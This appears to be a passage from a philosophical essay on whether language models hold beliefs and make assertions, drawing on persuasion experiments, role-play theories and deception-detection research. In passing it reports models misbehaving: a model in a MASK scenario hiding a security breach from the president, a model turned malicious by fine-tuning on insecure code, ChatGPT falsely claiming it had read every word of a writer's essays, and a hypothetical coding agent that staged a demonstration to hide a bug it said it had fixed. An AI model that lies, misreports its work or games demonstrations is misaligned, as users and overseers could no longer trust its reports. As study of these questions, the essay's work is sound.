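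Models responded more to what they read during a conversation, but were not always better at judging it. When told that an implanted fact contradicted something else it knew, a model tended to explain the contradiction away. When a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the truth, the model often gave up the false fact. But for most kinds of fact, a detailed false account had a similar effect on the original model, which had learned the truth in training. This is evidence of beliefs that change too easily when a source looks authoritative, as many people's do.

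### Stances that shift in conversation

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, tested opinions that nobody had implanted. They asked models to take sides on moral dilemmas and on how to handle potentially unsafe requests. Another model then either debated with the models or tried to persuade them over ten rounds, and the researchers asked again. The researchers also tested behaviour by giving the models tasks in which each action implied a stance, as choosing a vegan restaurant implies some support for veganism. The table shows how often each model changed sides. The persuasion figures are for attempts that relied on information.

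| Model | Statements after debate | Actions after debate | Statements after persuasion | Actions after persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 40.6% | 72.7% | 43.3% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9% | 40.0% | 27.2% | 37.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 17.8% | 24.4% | 19.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 23.9% | 37.8% | 25.0% |

Models also changed some political stances when nobody was arguing with them. After reading up to 80,000 words by or about a political figure or movement, Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its answers and GPT-5 changed 13.5%. The changes were mostly smaller when the models did their own research, at 10.8% for Grok 4 and 1.7% for GPT-5. These models are more than a year old, so newer ones may change their answers more or less often.

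### No belief, or a weak one

These results may mean that the models had no beliefs, since they changed their answers so easily. They may also mean that the models had beliefs but held them weakly, or revised them on poor evidence.

Weak evidence can reverse a weakly held belief. If a model's credence in a claim is 0.60, and it receives evidence that is twice as likely if the claim is false as if it is true, its credence should fall to 0.43, and its answer will change. If its credence starts at 0.99, the same evidence should lower it only to 0.98. We would expect models to have weak opinions on hard moral dilemmas and borderline requests, so frequent changes there don't show that models would give up a belief about Burundi as easily.

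On a scale of agreement from 0 to 100, GPT-5's opinions moved an average of 29 points towards the other side, including cases where it didn't change sides. The type of argument made little difference. GPT-5 changed sides 72.7% of the time after arguments from information, 65.7% after appeals to empathy and 64.4% after appeals to what prominent people thought. This looks more like a general readiness to give way than careful thinking, though a careful thinker might also find all three types persuasive on a moral question.

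The changes in behaviour suggest that more than the models' words changed, since a model that was only agreeing out of politeness would probably not make different choices in a later task. But the changes in actions matched the changes in statements only loosely. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its actions more often than its statements, and Geng and colleagues found that statements shifted early in a conversation while actions kept shifting. Statements and actions could also both change because the model had taken on a different role.

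Persuading a model in conversation doesn't change its parameters, so without a saved memory it will start the next conversation with its old view. The model's lasting opinion, if it has one, is whatever its parameters lead it to say before anyone argues with it.

I think the second reading is better for plain facts. Models defended many implanted facts against direct challenge, drew consequences from them and acted on them, which would be hard to explain if they had no stable states of this kind. The evidence is weaker for moral and political stances, where some of the models' answers may express no settled opinion, like a person's answer to a survey question she has never considered.

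### Held but not integrated

Human delusions can resist argument yet have little influence on a person's other beliefs. A man with Capgras delusion may insist, despite all evidence, that his wife is an impostor, yet never look for his real wife. The psychiatrist Eugen Bleuler described patients who claimed to be emperors or popes but carried on with ordinary chores. Philosophers disagree about whether such people really believe what they say.

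The model treated the cubic law of gravity somewhat like a delusion, relying on it in some settings and rejecting it in others. But it gave the law up when asked to look for mistakes, whereas a delusion tends to persist under that kind of scrutiny. When a fact appears only in the instructions, it affects many of the model's other answers, but the model drops it when challenged. This is nearly the reverse of a delusion and closer to supposing something for the sake of argument.

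The cake temperature did better on both counts, since the model used it in indirect reasoning and defended it. On the graded view in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, it would score higher than a typical delusion for how well it combines with other beliefs, though neither scores well for responding to evidence. If the man with Capgras delusion believes his wife is an impostor, then a model's failure to draw some of the consequences of a claim doesn't alone show that it lacks the belief. Some would deny that he believes it because it has so little effect on the rest of his life, but that reason doesn't apply to the model and the cake temperature.

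## Whether a model's statements are assertions, and whose

When Bob tells Alice that Burundi is south of Rwanda, she concludes that he believes it, because he has asserted it and seems sincere. A recorded announcement at a railway station is also a meaningful sentence, but nobody thinks the loudspeaker believes that the train is late. To infer a chatbot's beliefs from its statements, we need to know whether anyone is asserting those statements and, if so, who.

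### What it takes to assert something

A person can say a sentence without asserting it. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, point out that someone might say "N'Djamena is the capital of Chad" just to test a microphone. Philosophers disagree about what an assertion requires beyond saying the sentence.

On one account, to assert something is to express a belief. Liars assert things they don't believe, so defenders of this account usually require only that the speaker be able to believe or disbelieve what she says. H. P. Grice added intentions about the listener. To tell Alice that Burundi is to the south, Bob must intend her to believe it, to recognise that intention, and to believe him partly because she recognises it. If he just left an atlas open where she would see it, he would be letting her find out rather than telling her.

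On this account, whether a chatbot can assert anything depends on whether it has beliefs and intentions. Williams and Bayne think it may have something close to both. They cite the truth directions that Marks and Tegmark found as evidence for belief, and "function vectors" as evidence for intention. Function vectors are patterns of activation that make a model carry out a task, such as translating into Spanish, across a wide range of prompts. Grice's conditions are harder to meet, and in 2024 Williams and Bayne judged models' reasoning about other minds to be brittle at best. They add that Grice may demand too much even of adults, who often use cruder ways to keep track of what others think.

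A second account treats assertion as a commitment. If Bob asserts that Burundi is to the south, he should give Alice his reasons if she doubts it, avoid contradicting himself, and take it back if the atlas proves him wrong. Williams and Bayne think advanced chatbots do all this impressively, though far from perfectly. But a liar takes on the same commitment as an honest speaker, so making one doesn't show that the speaker believes the claim.

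It is also unclear who bears a chatbot's commitments. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes a case in which a German medical practice blamed its website's chatbot for misleading claims. The Higher Regional Court of Hamm rejected the defence that the chatbot was a third party and held the practice liable, as a Canadian court had done with another company in 2024. Such liability does not show that a chatbot believes its claims, since a practice would be equally liable for a false claim on a printed leaflet, which has no beliefs.

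Other philosophers define assertion by a rule, such as that one should assert only what one knows. Someone who states a guess as fact breaks this rule but still makes an assertion, which is why others can criticise them for guessing. A chatbot's mistakes therefore don't show that it asserts nothing. It makes assertions only if the rule applies to it, just as moving chess pieces counts as playing chess only if the rules of chess are in force. Some philosophers say that a speaker must understand the rule or intend to follow it, which again makes assertion depend on mental states.

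### Being answerable for what one says

Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, propose that an asserter's outputs must have the function of describing how things are, and that the people it talks to must be able to sanction it. A model trained only to predict text fails the first requirement. A model fine-tuned to give correct answers may meet it, but Butlin and Viebahn argue that such a model still can't be sanctioned.

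As Williams and Bayne explain the argument, a sanction works only if listeners keep track of a speaker's credibility, the speaker is sensitive to this, and losing credibility is bad for the speaker. People keep track of how reliable chatbots are, and training on human ratings makes some models sensitive to such judgments. But Butlin and Viebahn see little reason to think that anything is bad for a chatbot, since that would probably require it to be conscious or to care about something. They compare it to a thermometer that cleans and recalibrates itself after people have pressed a button enough times to report wrong readings, which corrects the thermometer without punishing it.

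This is a weak argument against models having beliefs, though it may be right about sanctions. A man who had stopped caring about anything would be hard to sanction, but he could still believe that Burundi is south of Rwanda.

Williams and Bayne compare chatbots to toddlers instead. A toddler who answers "zoo!" when someone asks what she did today seems to be telling us something, although she has only a limited grasp of other minds and of the rules of assertion, and losing credibility isn't bad for her in any robust sense. They call this "proto-assertion", meaning speech that has only some of the features of assertion, or has them to a limited degree. They think the term also describes chatbots, which, unlike the thermometer, can defend and explain what they say and switch between stating, asking and pretending.

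Williams and Bayne consider two alternatives. The first is that a chatbot speaks on somebody else's behalf, like an eight-year-old whose father sends her to buy flour. That fits the medical practice's chatbot fairly well, but when a general-purpose assistant answers a question about Rwanda, it is usually not passing on anybody's statement. The second is that talking to a chatbot is a game of make-believe in which the chatbot is a prop, like a cardboard box that children use as a fire engine. Williams and Bayne object that this leaves no deep difference between a chatbot and a calculator.

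### Why assertion is not independent evidence of belief

Suppose someone argues from BOT's answer to a belief as follows:

1. BOT asserts that Burundi is south of Rwanda.
2. BOT is sincere.
3. Anyone who sincerely asserts something believes it.
4. So BOT believes that Burundi is south of Rwanda.

If only something capable of belief can make assertions, we have to show that BOT can have beliefs before we can show that it asserts anything. If assertion requires only a commitment, it is easier to show that BOT asserts something, but we still have to show that it is sincere, meaning that it says what it believes. Arguing from BOT's assertions to its beliefs is therefore circular on either account.

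We don't notice the circle with Bob because we already know that he has beliefs and only want to find out what they are. If other evidence showed that a model had beliefs, its statements could help us identify them in the same way. Williams and Bayne reason in this order, using evidence of belief-like states inside models to argue that chatbots come close to asserting.

What a chatbot writes can still be evidence. If BOT gives the same answer in different words, supports it with relevant reasons and withdraws it when someone shows it a better source, we can ask what explains this behaviour without first deciding whether to call its answers assertions.

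### The argument that models' words mean nothing

*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, by the philosophers Anandi Hattiangadi and Anders Schoubye, denies that chatbots even produce meaningful sentences. The argument is short:

1. Words have a meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has the right kinds of intentions and beliefs.
2. Language models don't have them.
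3. So the outputs of language models are meaningless.

To support the claim about intentions, Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine that Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment. What Sita said still seems false, so what she meant by "bat" must have depended on her intention. The same goes for words that seem unambiguous, because any string of letters could have meant something else. "Boot", for example, means footwear in Canada but can mean part of a car in Britain. The intention doesn't have to be explicit, as long as Sita's thought about the animal explains why she spoke.

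Some philosophers reply that words can get their meaning from the community that uses them. Suppose Lucy reads on a website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and repeats it to her teacher. Gödel proved it, so her only belief about Peano is false, but she is still talking about Peano, because she picked up his name from people who use it for him. A model picks up names from people's writing too. Hattiangadi and Schoubye, following Saul Kripke, answer that to borrow a name, a speaker must intend to use it as others do. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark isn't using it to talk about the emperor.

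Cappelen and Dever have suggested that a name refers to the main source of the information that a system associates with it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that many people share a name. If most of a model's information about "Muhammad" came from texts about the boxer, then on Cappelen and Dever's account, a chatbot telling another Muhammad his credit score would be talking about the boxer.

A third reply is that some words get their meaning from their role in reasoning. Anyone who accepts "A and B" should accept A, so a model that follows such rules might mean *and* by "and". Hattiangadi and Schoubye point out that an electrical switch can follow the same pattern without meaning anything, with "on" and "off" in place of "true" and "false".

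Hattiangadi and Schoubye don't deny that people learn from chatbots. If an ant's trail in the sand happened to spell out Sita's sentence, a passer-by might read it as if a competent speaker had written it. They call what the reader supplies "ersatz meaning", and think readers supply it for chatbots too.

Their claim about what models lack is the weaker part of the argument. They say that a network encodes "bat" as the same list of numbers whether the text is about animals or cricket. This is true only of the numbers it starts with. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, describe how attention then adds information from earlier words. After "Michael Jordan plays", for example, the network can combine the two names, retrieve what it has stored about the player and predict "basketball". The numbers for "bat" can also come to differ between a story about caves and a report of a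 cricket match.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye also argue that a transformer can't tell whether its numbers stand for words or for proteins, since developers can train it on either. But nerves from the eye and the ear carry similar electrical signals, and people still see and hear. Hattiangadi and Schoubye cite *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) for the difficulty of connecting a model's numbers to the world, but the paper argues that models can overcome it. Training on human preferences can give their internal states the function of tracking things in the world, and in limited domains text prediction alone may be enough.

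*Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, by Matthew Stone and Una Stojnić, rejects the claim about intentions instead. They think that meaning is "a low bar" and that a sentence can have its ordinary meaning even if no mind produced it. In one of their examples, the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose among her essays. It told her that it was reading "every word" and quoted lines she had never written. Its statements could be false only if they meant something, though Hattiangadi and Schoubye could answer that the statements were false on the meaning Guinzburg gave them.

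Neither side's view of meaning helps much in deciding whether a model has beliefs. If Stone and Stojnić are right, a sentence can be meaningful without a believer behind it, so a model's meaningful sentences aren't evidence that it has beliefs. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a model's words are meaningless because it lacks suitable beliefs, so they can't use that meaninglessness to show that it has no beliefs without arguing in a circle.

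### A character without an actor

The assertions may be made by a character that the model plays. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds recommended describing chatbots this way in *Role play with large language models* (2023). We could then say that the character believes Burundi is to the south without attributing that belief to the model, just as we say that Hamlet believes his uncle is a murderer. Shanahan later wrote that this lets people use human terms for chatbots "with a degree of impunity".

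Role play explains some false statements well, such as Claude's promise to make deliveries in a blue blazer. As Shevlin notes in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, Shanahan and his co-authors avoided strong claims about what underlies the role play. Shevlin also considers a stronger view, on which a model has no mental states and only plays characters that have them.

His objection is that a role needs a player, and that the player's own understanding explains why we can predict the character. One reply is that training on human text is enough to make the character predictable. Shevlin compares this to "exquisite corpse", a Surrealist game in which each player adds some words or part of a drawing after seeing only a fragment of what came before. The result usually makes sense although nobody planned it. A model might likewise piece together a convincing character from patterns in what people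 have written, though Shevlin thinks this fits base models better than today's assistants. The reply also explains only where the model's ability came from, not how the network produces its answers, which might involve beliefs.

Even so, the objection doesn't show that the player believes what the character says. An actress with a script can play a geographer without knowing any geography. If she is improvising and someone asks her which country lies south of Rwanda, she needs to know that it is Burundi. If she is playing a man who is bad at geography, she can say "Tanzania" without believing it. A chatbot improvises most of what it writes, so when it plays a reliable expert, its correct answers suggest that it has the information. To find out whether it also believes them, we need to know what happens when it plays someone else.

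The evidence on this is mixed. Beckmann and Butlin report research in which models played historical figures convincingly while their internal representations of truth stayed largely intact, as we would expect of an actor who keeps her own opinions. But Lampinen and colleagues found that when two characters argued about consciousness, a factuality direction swung back and forth depending on which one was speaking.

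*Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) reports that ten models trained on the immediate reactions that someone with a certain core belief would have also shifted towards that belief in their other choices, even when playing other roles. The shift depended on presenting the reactions in training as the model's own replies. The belief therefore seems to have entered through the model's usual character and spread to other roles.

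### The weights, the conversation or the character

If a model has beliefs, we can still ask what exactly has them. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), Chalmers approaches this question using "quasi-beliefs". A system has a quasi-belief if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something with the belief, whether or not it really has it. An interpretationist sees little difference between quasi-beliefs and beliefs, while a representationalist would also look inside the system to decide whether a belief is real. Chalmers wants a candidate for what has the beliefs that actually processes the inputs and produces the outputs, lasts through a conversation, and has coherent quasi-beliefs. The table lists the candidates he discusses and one that Beckmann and Butlin add.

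| Candidate | What it is | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model | The architecture and weights, which many conversations share | It behaves very differently in different conversations |
| The hardware | The chips that run the model | One conversation can move between data centres, and one chip can serve many conversations |
| The conversation | One model as it runs in one conversation | Its character can change completely partway through |
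| The thread | A whole conversation, even if the service switches models | A new model replaces the old one's internal states |
| The character in one conversation | The part of a conversation in which one stable character is active | A new character starts with access to the old one's thoughts |
| The character across conversations | The mechanisms in a model that produce one stable character | Its separate conversations don't share their memories |

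Chalmers favours the thread. Beckmann and Butlin think the strongest candidates are the conversation and the two kinds of character.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch argues that too little connects one step of a conversation to the next for any lasting mind to exist, because the steps share only the transcript and the same weights. Beckmann and Butlin reply that a transformer also keeps internal results from every earlier token and reuses them. When Llama 3 70B predicts the token after the first hundred, it draws on these results through 8 attention heads in each of 80 layers, which makes 64,000 separate connections (8 × 80 × 100).

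Some of these results work like intentions. When researchers asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it represented "rabbit" before starting the line, which ended "like a starving rabbit". If another model had taken over after Claude wrote "His hunger", it would have received the words but not the plan, and might have ended the line with "habit" instead. Beckmann and Butlin therefore think that switching models probably means switching to a different mind, which counts against the thread.

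The case for attributing a model's assertions to its characters is that some characters are surprisingly stable. Researchers trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it then gave malicious answers to half of a set of questions, many of them unrelated to code. Versions trained on secure code never did. Training on insecure code seems to have activated a malicious character that the model could already produce.

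Beckmann and Butlin also studied how a character persists through a conversation. They took a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B had drifted into playing a conscious being, and edited the stored results from its earlier replies without changing the words. They asked "who are you?" ten times with the edit and ten times without it. The model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time without the edit, and a language model every time with it. So the character depended on the network's internal states as well as the transcript.

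A complete change of character doesn't have to mean a new believer. Phineas Gage, a railway worker, became impulsive and irreverent after an iron rod went through his brain, but most people think he was still the same person, and he kept his memories. A model's new character also keeps access to the earlier conversation. Beckmann and Butlin admit that this is a real problem for counting each character in a conversation as a separate mind.

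Perhaps no single candidate, whether the weights, a conversation or a character, holds every belief. The information that Burundi is south of Rwanda is in the weights and affects answers in many conversations. If a user mentions that her dog is called Rex, that information is available only in that conversation, unless the system saves it. A model's opinion that it is conscious may belong to one character and disappear when the character does. In each case, a functionalist can identify the state that guides the answers and then ask how far its influence extends.

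The choice of believer also affects how we interpret experiments. Smolin and Wilder asked most of their questions in separate prompts. If the believer is a single conversation, then the probability and the bet came from different believers, and the results show that believers with the same weights tend to agree. The MASK test counts a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model said in other conversations. If each conversation can have its own beliefs, the contradiction alone doesn't show that anyone lied.

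### Harder to interpret than a dog

In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that these problems often make beliefs harder to attribute to language models than to people or animals. An agent's belief, desire and action are related, so if we know two of them, we can often work out the third. We can usually guess what an animal wants, such as food or safety. If a dog jumps up at a kitchen counter, it probably believes there is food there. It is much less clear what a model wants, if it wants anything. In a simple chat, it also does nothing except write, so we have no separate action to compare with its words.

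Context makes it harder to tell whether a model is asserting something, because similar instructions can either change its beliefs or lead it to pretend. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and then found it very difficult to persuade Gemini otherwise. The instruction "Pretend you are Qwen" didn't have the same effect. They concluded that the plain instruction had probably changed what Gemini believed about itself.

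The result was different for a MASK prompt that cast Gemini as a Secret Service agent guarding documents under the White House, with a reason to hide a security breach from the president. Gemini told the president that everything was secure, but it wrote its reply like a story, describing how it snapped to attention. When the researchers told models playing such parts to stop and describe themselves, the models almost always dropped the part. A false statement in a story isn't a lie, and Smith and colleagues doubt that Gemini believed it was in that situation.

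A person would be much harder to convince that he was somebody else, but he has memories, documents and friends as evidence of who he is. Gemini has far less evidence about which model it is, so it may be reasonable for it to accept the identity given in its instructions. The fact that it easily changed its answer about its name therefore doesn't show that it would change its answer about Burundi as easily.

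Smith and colleagues think it may help to study agents, because agents' actions can contradict what they say. They warn that realistic tasks also allow more explanations of what an agent does. Still, suppose a coding agent reports that it has fixed how a program handles leap years, then arranges a demonstration that avoids 29 February. Its choice of dates would be better evidence of what it believes about the program than its report.
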